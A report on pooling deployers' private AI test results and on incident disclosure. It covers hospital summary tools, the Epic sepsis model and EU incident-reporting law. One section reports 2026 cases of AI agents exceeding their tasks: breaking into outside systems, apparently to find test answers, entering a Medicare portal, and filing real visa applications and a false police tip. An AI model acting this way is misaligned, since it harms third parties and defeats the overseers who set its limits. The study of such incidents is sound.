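On average, about 12 of the 200 hospitals will see the failure, nearly all only once. Together they will have about 12 failures in 60,000 runs, a rate of 0.02% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.010% to 0.035%. From the combined results, the hospital with 20,000 discharges a year could expect about four bad summaries annually, and probably between two and seven. From its own clean test, it could conclude only that there would be fewer than 200.

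Pooling the results also makes changes much easier to detect. Suppose the provider updates the model and the failure becomes ten times as common, at 1 in 500. If every hospital repeats its test, each still has a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and a hospital that sees one can't tell whether the tool has got worse or the result was chance. But the expected number of failures across all 200 hospitals rises from 12 to 120. Even the first 20 hospitals to retest would be enough to reveal the change, since they would expect 12 failures between them, compared with about one at the old rate.

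Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the update only doubled the rate, the expected count would rise from 12 to 24, and a standard comparison of the two counts would fail to detect the change about half the time.

### When the average describes nobody

The pooled rate is an average and may not match the rate at any hospital. Suppose the tool works perfectly at 198 hospitals but omits an allergy from one in 50 summaries at the other two, perhaps because both run an old version of their record software. The expected number of failures in 300 runs is six at each of those two hospitals, so the expected total is again 12 in 60,000. The pooled rate of 0.02% is then too high for the 198 hospitals where the tool never fails, and is only a hundredth of the true rate at the other two.

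The remedy also differs, since a fault spread thinly across all the hospitals needs a repair by the provider, while a fault at two hospitals calls for a check of their software. Each of those two hospitals has a 99.8% chance of catching the failure in its own private tests, so pooling results helps most with failures that are rare everywhere.

Analysts can tell the two situations apart if they know whether the failures occurred one each at 12 hospitals or about six each at two. Code numbers in place of hospital names are enough to show which failures came from the same site. To find the cause, analysts also need to know what software each site runs, and an unusual set-up may reveal which hospital it is. Removing identifying details from reports to protect the hospitals is likely to remove this information too.

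Averages have concealed local problems in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Under US guidelines, a hiring process may deserve investigation if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But among positions with enough data to test separately, 10.62% failed the test for Black applicants. An earlier analysis by the vendor's researchers had reported only the aggregate and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

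### Whether deployers share failures

How far a failure spreads depends on how much the deployers' systems have in common. In the simplest case, two deployers run an identical model on identical input and get the same answer. Companies shared 42 of pymetrics' models, so anyone who applied to two companies with the same model received the same score from both. Few people did, yet of the applicants who tried for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent fictitious applications to 108 large US firms with no common screening system. Rejections there, by contrast, matched what independence predicts.

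But a rejection is not necessarily an error, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. Different models also often scored the same data, because pymetrics reused each person's assessment game results for up to 330 days.

Systems from separate providers share failures too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three on each of eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. When one system improved, on average only about 10% of the gain came on cases that both of the others had got wrong.

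Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models answering questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

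Nikhil Garg, one of those researchers, has since helped to show how fragile such findings are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) used much the same data but allowed for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. This doesn't prove that the models are diverse, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, questions that fall in it look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared as they added other companies' models.

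The dispute matters less for the decision to share a warning, because hospitals learn what to test for either way. The warning about allergies is useful to hospitals with any product if long medication lists are hard for every model, and to hospitals that run the affected model if the weakness is peculiar to it.

Shared errors are a more immediate problem for a hospital that uses a second model to grade the first one's drafts. Let the two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

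*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged the same claims. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one method of reading them, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

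The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would lower it to 2.9%. A hospital choosing a grader should therefore consider the grader's accuracy at least as much as who made it.

None of these studies examines whether one language model still fails on the same kinds of record after each of the 200 hospitals has added its own prompts and software, which is what the hospitals would most like to know. The nearest evidence is from an older paper. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that systems with shared components would fail the same people. In its experiments, sharing training data generally had this effect, but sharing an underlying model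 gave mixed results. Systems shared more failures when developers left the common model unchanged and trained a small addition to it than when they retrained the whole model.

A hospital that buys a summary tool usually does not modify the model, which suggests that it sees many of the same failures as other buyers. But this is a large extrapolation from experiments with much smaller models on image and text classification. The surrounding software can also affect results a great deal, as the 11-point gap between two products running the same Claude model showed.

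### Problems with the count

The figure of 60,000 runs was calculated as if the runs were independent. But a hospital short of time might build its 300 cases by making small changes to a few real records. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this kind of reuse affects the reliability of scores, using school mathematics problems written from templates. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

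With *m* variants from each source and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which statisticians call the design effect. Qiu estimated *ρ* at about 0.74 for the mathematics templates. If *ρ* were the same for medical records, 300 cases made from 30 records would be worth about 39 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would rise from 1% to nearly 8%. Nobody knows the right value for discharge summaries. For programming tasks from the same software project, *ρ* was only about 0.04, which would put the bound at 1.3%.

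If the supplier gave every hospital the same 300 sample cases, the 60,000 pooled runs would show very precisely how the tool handles those 300 patients, but little about how it handles other patients.

Hospitals may also disagree about what to count. Suppose half of them record every missing allergy, and the other half record only those that could kill, which make up a third of the omissions. The expected total falls from 12 to 8, although the tool is no better. A hospital that files the omission under "missing field" may add nothing to the total. Common record formats would help if hospitals adopted them before testing.

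Some hospitals will choose difficult cases on purpose, as OpenAI recommends. If the failure is ten times as common in patients with long medication lists, a hospital that tests only those patients has a 45% chance of finding it instead of 6%. This takes little extra effort and no outside help. But the resulting failure rate applies only to difficult patients, and it would inflate the pooled figure if nobody marked the cases as selected.

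The most damaging gap is the missing total of test runs. Other hospitals can learn what to look for from twelve reports of dropped allergies, but those reports could come from 6,000 runs or 600,000, and the rate would differ a hundredfold. If the number of reports later doubled, the tool might have got worse, or twice as many hospitals might have tested it. Drug regulators have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use such reports to classify how frequent a side effect is.

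### Choosing results after seeing them

The numbers go furthest wrong when the decision to report depends on the result. The same 200 tests can support very different conclusions:

| Who reports | Failures | Runs | What the reports suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 hospitals | 12 | 60,000 | 0.02% |
| Only the 12 that saw a failure | 12 | 3,600 | 0.33% |
| Only the 188 that saw none | 0 | 56,400 | below about 0.005% |

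A scheme that collects only failures will make the tool look about 17 times worse than it is. A supplier that quotes only satisfied customers could truthfully announce that 188 hospitals had found no missing allergies in 56,400 tests. Applying the rule of three to those tests would give an upper bound of about a quarter of the true rate.

No one seems to have measured how often deployers' results get filtered like this. The best-documented case involves providers on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers had tested several versions of a model in private and could choose to publish only the best one's score. They collected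 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main board.

Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was well within the error bars of about 20 points either way, but a provider free to choose would have published the higher score. With error bars of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

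The paper's own estimates of the gain, which come from a simulation, are larger and inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it fades as new votes arrive. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it.

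Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the lead researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The operators did not dispute the count of Meta's versions, and the direction of the bias follows from simple mathematics. The size of the bias is much less certain, though luck alone seems to add tens of points at most. Some of the remaining gain may be real, because a provider that tests different versions can learn which one people prefer.

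LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. That remedy works because visitors keep voting after the release. Hospitals that have finished their tests produce no new results, so a supplier's selection of the 188 clean results could go uncorrected for as long as the other 12 stayed private.

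## How failures seen in private have become public

The summary tool and its 200 hospitals are hypothetical, but American hospitals have had a similar experience with a real product. Several years after that product came out, one deployer did publish its findings.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until later. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. Some 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it by 2021.

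One of them was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, where researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis.

The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model would get 1, and a coin toss would get 0.5. Epic's model got 0.63 at Michigan, so it put more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order. Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic's own documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

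At the alert threshold Michigan had adopted, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients, and only about one in eight of those flagged had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis.

Epic replied that this threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more patients, and that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes Epic's claim that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported the same 183 patients as a sign of weakness, since they were only 7% of those with sepsis. Epic's argument about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more patients, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

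Most of the disagreement came from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A later Michigan study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports his criticism. The model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received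 treatment or tests.

Epic said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and that its customer website carried accuracy measurements. Outsiders could not see this material, and the Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Hospitals that read Epic's documents would have found figures that were honestly calculated but measured something less useful.

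Any large hospital could have discovered the problem itself, unlike the missing allergies, which were too rare for one hospital to measure. With 100 sepsis cases among about 1,400 admissions, a hospital could measure the AUROC to within about 0.06 either way, enough to tell 0.63 from 0.76. Some of the other 169 customers may have found the problem before Michigan published, but they had no obligation to tell the rest.

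### What happened after publication

Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It trains on each hospital's own past patients and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

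This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up. They were hard to get, though, and the paper's source for them is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic. The new version also has limits that a single score doesn't show. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable. That removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site.

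The second version fixed several faults that outside researchers had identified. This suggests that publication helped, although Epic might have made the same changes anyway. Other deployers reacted slowly. In August 2025, four years after a leading medical journal published the Michigan study's warning, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original. Some may have had good reason to keep it, since it performed well at one of the four health systems.

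### How few local tests reach a journal

The case also gives a rough idea of how much private testing gets published. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for journal articles published between January 2018 and August 2025 that tested any of Epic's prediction tools on new patients and gave an AUROC. They found 22 studies from 34 sites, but only three studies covered the first sepsis model. Two were from Michigan, and the third covered nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Ten hospitals had therefore contributed published results on a product that hundreds were using. Wong and colleagues cite one more study, from two county emergency departments.

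The national surveys showed that many hundreds of hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy, and Epic has about 41% of the market for inpatient record systems. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the surveys covered models from every supplier and some of the checks were probably brief. Even so, the published studies can be only a small fraction of the tests that hospitals ran.

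Most of the missing results probably went unpublished because hospitals have little reason to spend months turning a routine check into an article and journals have little reason to print it, not because anyone wanted to keep them secret. Publication seems to depend heavily on whether a hospital employs researchers. Five of the 22 studies came wholly or partly from the University of Michigan, and many of the others came from institutions such as Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic.

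It is hard to guess what the unpublished tests would show. Researchers may find it easier to publish a surprising failure than a confirmation, in which case the unpublished results are better on average. But hospitals without researchers may be worse at setting up the models, so their results could be worse. The published results are mixed. For Epic's index of patients likely to deteriorate, the combined AUROC from outside tests was 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, Epic's figures were higher than the combined outside results, by as much as 0.13 for end-of-life care and at least 0.11 for sepsis.

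Risk scores are also easier to check than most AI output. An editorial published with the Michigan study warned that more complex tools might be too hard to check locally, in which case their developers would have to publish more. In 2026, the public did learn about failures of AI agents mainly from developers, who did not always disclose them by choice.

### Agents that acted outside their instructions

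During 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted against real organisations without being asked to, mostly during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent spent five days breaking into outside computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test. Another OpenAI agent, whose task was to research medical spending, got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs that case from documents released to parliament, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) covers the government's announcement.

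*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies while an outside firm, Irregular, was testing it. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models filed 20 real applications on a US State Department website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a US congressman, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

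| Case | Who found and disclosed it | Time from event to public disclosure | Did an outsider force it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI announced it in late July | A few weeks at most | Possibly | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI found it in old records and told the agency; the government announced it in September | 14 weeks | The affected government published it, but learned of it from OpenAI | Information Age; Coker |
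| Gemini, May | Google confirmed a newspaper's report in September | About four months | Yes, a newspaper rather than a victim | Kerns |
| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic told the government and disclosed them in October | About five months for the first, one to two for the rest | No | Hoefer; EconoTimes |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October | Two to three months | No | Hoefer |
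| UK test, July | The institute disclosed its own test on 4 August | Five weeks at most | No | Office of Rep. Greg Casar |

The entry for Hugging Face is uncertain because a breached company can disclose the breach itself. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The paper does not list compulsory reports among these sources, and it is doubtful whether the law required any.

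### Slow to notice or slow to tell

When a failure becomes public months after it happened, part of the delay can be time in which nobody knew about it, even if the delay looks like concealment. The Medicare case has the best timeline. The agent got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the Australian agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next day, and the government had made the incident public by 24 September.

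Up to 54 of those 97 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and 14 more before the public heard. Only the 29-day delay was clearly due to OpenAI's silence. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The final 14-day delay was largely on the Australian side, where officials were checking the report and government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

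The false tip to the police shows the same pattern even more strongly. Anthropic took about two months to notice it and then told the police within a couple of weeks. The police understandably criticised the whole delay, since a false lead does as much damage whether the sender is hiding it or has not noticed it. But the two problems need different remedies. A duty to report quickly would have done little to shorten the two months before Anthropic noticed the tip, whereas better monitoring might have eliminated most of that time.

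Google had a different reason for not disclosing the episode, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and The Wall Street Journal. Google did not consider the episode an example of "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It called the episode a case of mistaken identity. The model had taken the companies' websites for part of the exercise, and Google said the model stopped once it identified the sites as real. A Google vice president said the model had "acted appropriately".

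This may be a fair description of the model's behavior. Kerns also reports that the test was apparently set up wrongly and that Gemini reportedly took no information. But the three companies still had an intruder, whatever the cause is called. The decision resembles the hypothetical hospital choosing the label "missing field", except that a reporter noticed this one. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

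It is not clear how long Google knew. Fischer and Presta say it waited nearly two months to tell the public, but the tests took place in May and the news broke in September, so they may be counting from when Google learned what had happened. Outsiders can usually date the event and the announcement, but only the company knows when its staff first noticed. In a second letter, Congressman Casar asked Anthropic again whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity in its tests before 23 July, and whether anyone had kept and reviewed the network logs. Anthropic's first reply had not answered the question about unusual activity.

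### What people found when they looked

Several organisations looked for their own failures and published what they found, which is the strongest evidence against the view that organisations generally conceal them. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for signs that a model had got out of a sealed test environment. It found three incidents involving outside organisations and announced them on 30 July, as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident in August and let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate it. The UK institute disclosed a failure in a test it was running itself.

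Anthropic's review also shows how a public warning can help other companies find failures. Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement and found three cases it had apparently missed. If OpenAI had repaired its test environment without announcing the problem, Anthropic might not have searched its records until much later.

The review is also unusual in reporting how many runs it covered. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that figure is not the risk that an agent will misbehave when it has the chance. If the test environment was properly sealed in most runs, the models could not have reached anyone outside it in those runs, and the rate among the rest would be much higher. For example, if only 1,000 runs had a way out, the rate among them would be about one in 333. To estimate the risk, a reader needs to know how many runs gave the model an opportunity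 to misbehave.

Anthropic also had more than these three incidents. One of the visa applications dated from May, well before the July review, but became public only in October. The July review concerned cybersecurity tests, so it may never have covered that run. The number of incidents Anthropic disclosed in August therefore depended partly on where it had looked.

PBS reports that Anthropic defends this kind of testing by saying developers need to learn what a model can do before they release it. That is a reasonable defence of private tests in general, since many failures would otherwise first appear when customers used the model. It needs qualifying here because the tests themselves caused the State Department to receive 20 unwanted applications. Without the tests, though, the model would still have tended to carry on with the real form when the practice one failed, and a customer might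 have encountered this later with more at stake.

Disclosure also brought criticism and scrutiny. The Australian prime minister criticised OpenAI's response, and members of Congress sent Anthropic lists of questions. After Anthropic reported the incidents involving government systems, the White House told AI developers that they must report such events, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Some of that pressure was deserved, but a hospital's lawyer who had followed these cases could easily conclude that organisations face more questions when they disclose more.

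### How far this applies to deployers

All the agent cases come from providers and evaluators. We cannot infer from them how often hospitals, banks or law firms keep failures to themselves, because those organisations work under very different conditions. OpenAI could search billions of past runs, while many hospitals would struggle to list the AI systems they use. If a company with that much data took up to 54 days to find a break-in at a government website, a deployer with poor records may never notice a less obvious failure, such as an omission.

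The press and governments also watch the large AI companies closely. A newspaper will ask Google about three hacked companies, but a reporter is unlikely to ask a hospital about a field missing from a draft. Every case in the table also affected somebody outside the organisation who might have noticed and complained, whereas nobody outside the hospital saw the allergy omission.

Kwon and Casper (2026) make a related argument in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* about AI systems that developers use only inside their own companies. Outsiders can learn about a product on sale from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, but they learn only what the company decides to tell them about a system it keeps internal. A deployer's test results are also private, but the situation is somewhat better because the product is on the market, so another hospital can buy the summary tool and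 find the same fault. Michigan discovered that Epic's sepsis model worked badly there without needing Epic's permission or any other hospital's results.

The evaluators are an exception, because a firm that works for several providers may see the same failure at more than one of them and recognise a pattern that each client would take for an isolated mistake. Irregular ran the Gemini tests, and the congressman's questions imply that it was also involved in the tests in which Anthropic's models reached three organisations. Deployers mostly test alone, so nobody sees the failures of several deployers together.

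### Why the hidden total stays unknown

It is tempting to treat the disclosed cases as the tip of an iceberg and guess at the rest. But the number of published failures depends on several things at once. Let *N* be the number of failures that occurred, *d* the share that somebody detected, and *r* the share of detected failures that somebody then disclosed. The expected number the public sees is

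*D* = *N* × *d* × *r*.

Suppose the public learns of six failures. They could come from an industry that detects nearly everything and says little, or from one that detects little and says nearly everything:

| | Detected (*d*) | Disclosed once detected (*r*) | Total failures | Known but kept private | Never noticed | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive | 90% | 10% | 67 | 54 | 7 | 6 |
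| Unobservant | 10% | 90% | 67 | 1 | 60 | 6 |

Both industries have had about 67 failures and published six. A disclosure law could bring out 54 more in the first industry but would bring out only one more in the second, where spending on monitoring would reveal far more. The total could also be much smaller than 67. If organisations detected and disclosed 90% of their failures, six published cases would imply only seven or eight altogether.

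Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The run of disclosures after July 2026 could mean that agents had become more dangerous, that companies had started searching old records, or that companies had become more willing to disclose failures. Anthropic's review is direct evidence that more searching contributed, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

The sepsis case comes closer to an estimate, because surveys give some idea of how many hospitals test and the journals show how many publish. The results of the unpublished tests are still unknown. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that published AUROCs for Epic's first model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic reported. A hospital that didn't publish might have found either poor or good performance.

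Two independent searches of the same records can help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose two reviewers separately check a year of discharge summaries for missing allergies. One finds 12 cases, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's cases, and so probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, which leaves about four that neither found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if some cases are easy to spot and others are hard, because both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones.

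An AI company could do this by letting an outside group search its runs without first seeing the company's list of known cases. Anthropic has agreed to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents, which could serve this purpose if METR searched all the runs and not only the known cases. A hospital could do it with two pharmacists if it had saved a year of drafts.

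## What incident-reporting laws catch and miss

A legal duty to report incidents can increase *r*, the share of known failures that somebody discloses, but it does little about failures that nobody has noticed. Most existing duties apply only after someone is seriously harmed, and the newest American ones bind only the companies that develop the most powerful models. Neither kind would cover the hypothetical hospital's dropped allergy, because it harmed no one and the hospital did not develop the model.

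### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act has the broadest of the new rules. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
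- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* notes that the Act neither defines a plain "incident" nor requires anyone to report one. The Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behavior. Deployers run tests to find these problems, but under the Act's definition of a serious incident, a finding becomes reportable only if it leads to one of the four results.

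Once there is harm, the Commission interprets the definition fairly broadly. It counts indirect causes, such as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor gives the wrong treatment as a result. It also counts an injury as serious if the patient has to go into hospital or stay there longer. If a doctor had relied on the faulty discharge summary and the patient had been readmitted with an allergic reaction, the omission would have met the definition.

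The Commission reads the part about fundamental rights more narrowly. It would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. An employer that tests its hiring software sees only its own applicants, so it may be unable to tell whether a problem is widespread. In the pymetrics data, about a tenth of the individual positions failed the four-fifths test even though the overall figures passed.

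The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or only loosely described, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

### Who has to tell whom

The main duty falls on the provider of a "high-risk" system, which includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, gives the deadlines. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms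 people in several member states.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. That authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should receive reports from the whole EU and could spot a pattern that no single hospital or country could see. But Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

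The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The Commission's draft mentions software updates and configuration changes as possible examples. The hospital's staff rewrote the prompt as soon as they understood the problem, which was sensible after a harmless test, but a provider that did the same after a patient was injured could be destroying evidence.

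Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A hospital whose provider did not answer would have to report and investigate the failure of a model it probably cannot inspect.

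Article 26 also imposes a duty that applies even without harm, although the Commission's draft does not discuss it. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. This is the closest the Act comes to covering the dropped allergy. But the risk must exceed what is reasonable for the product, and a hospital that has already added a line to its prompt may decide that no such risk remains.

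### Duties that exist mostly on paper

For now, these rules have little effect on deployers. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the central rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including deployers' duties under Article 26.

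Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the new regulation doesn't postpone it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. So the provider's duty to report already formally applies.

It is hard to see whom Article 73 binds, though. The regulation postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, which are in the first section of Chapter III. The amended Article 111 also leaves out high-risk systems that went on the market before those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. On a plain reading, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, and a product sold before then could remain outside it for years if its design stayed much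 the same. An authority might argue for a different reading, since it would be odd for lawmakers to leave in force a duty that bound no one.

The draft guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. Several lists in the draft end in empty brackets where further examples should go. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

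A separate duty in Article 55 already has some force. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Commission has published a template for these reports, which makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

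The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that he found the supervisors very cooperative before August and that they now expect companies to have prepared. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. The supplier of the summary tool could use that channel to report a fault in the underlying model. The hospital would have only the complaint tool, which it is not obliged to use.

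### American law

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its own law, SB 53, that September. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using computing power above a very high threshold.

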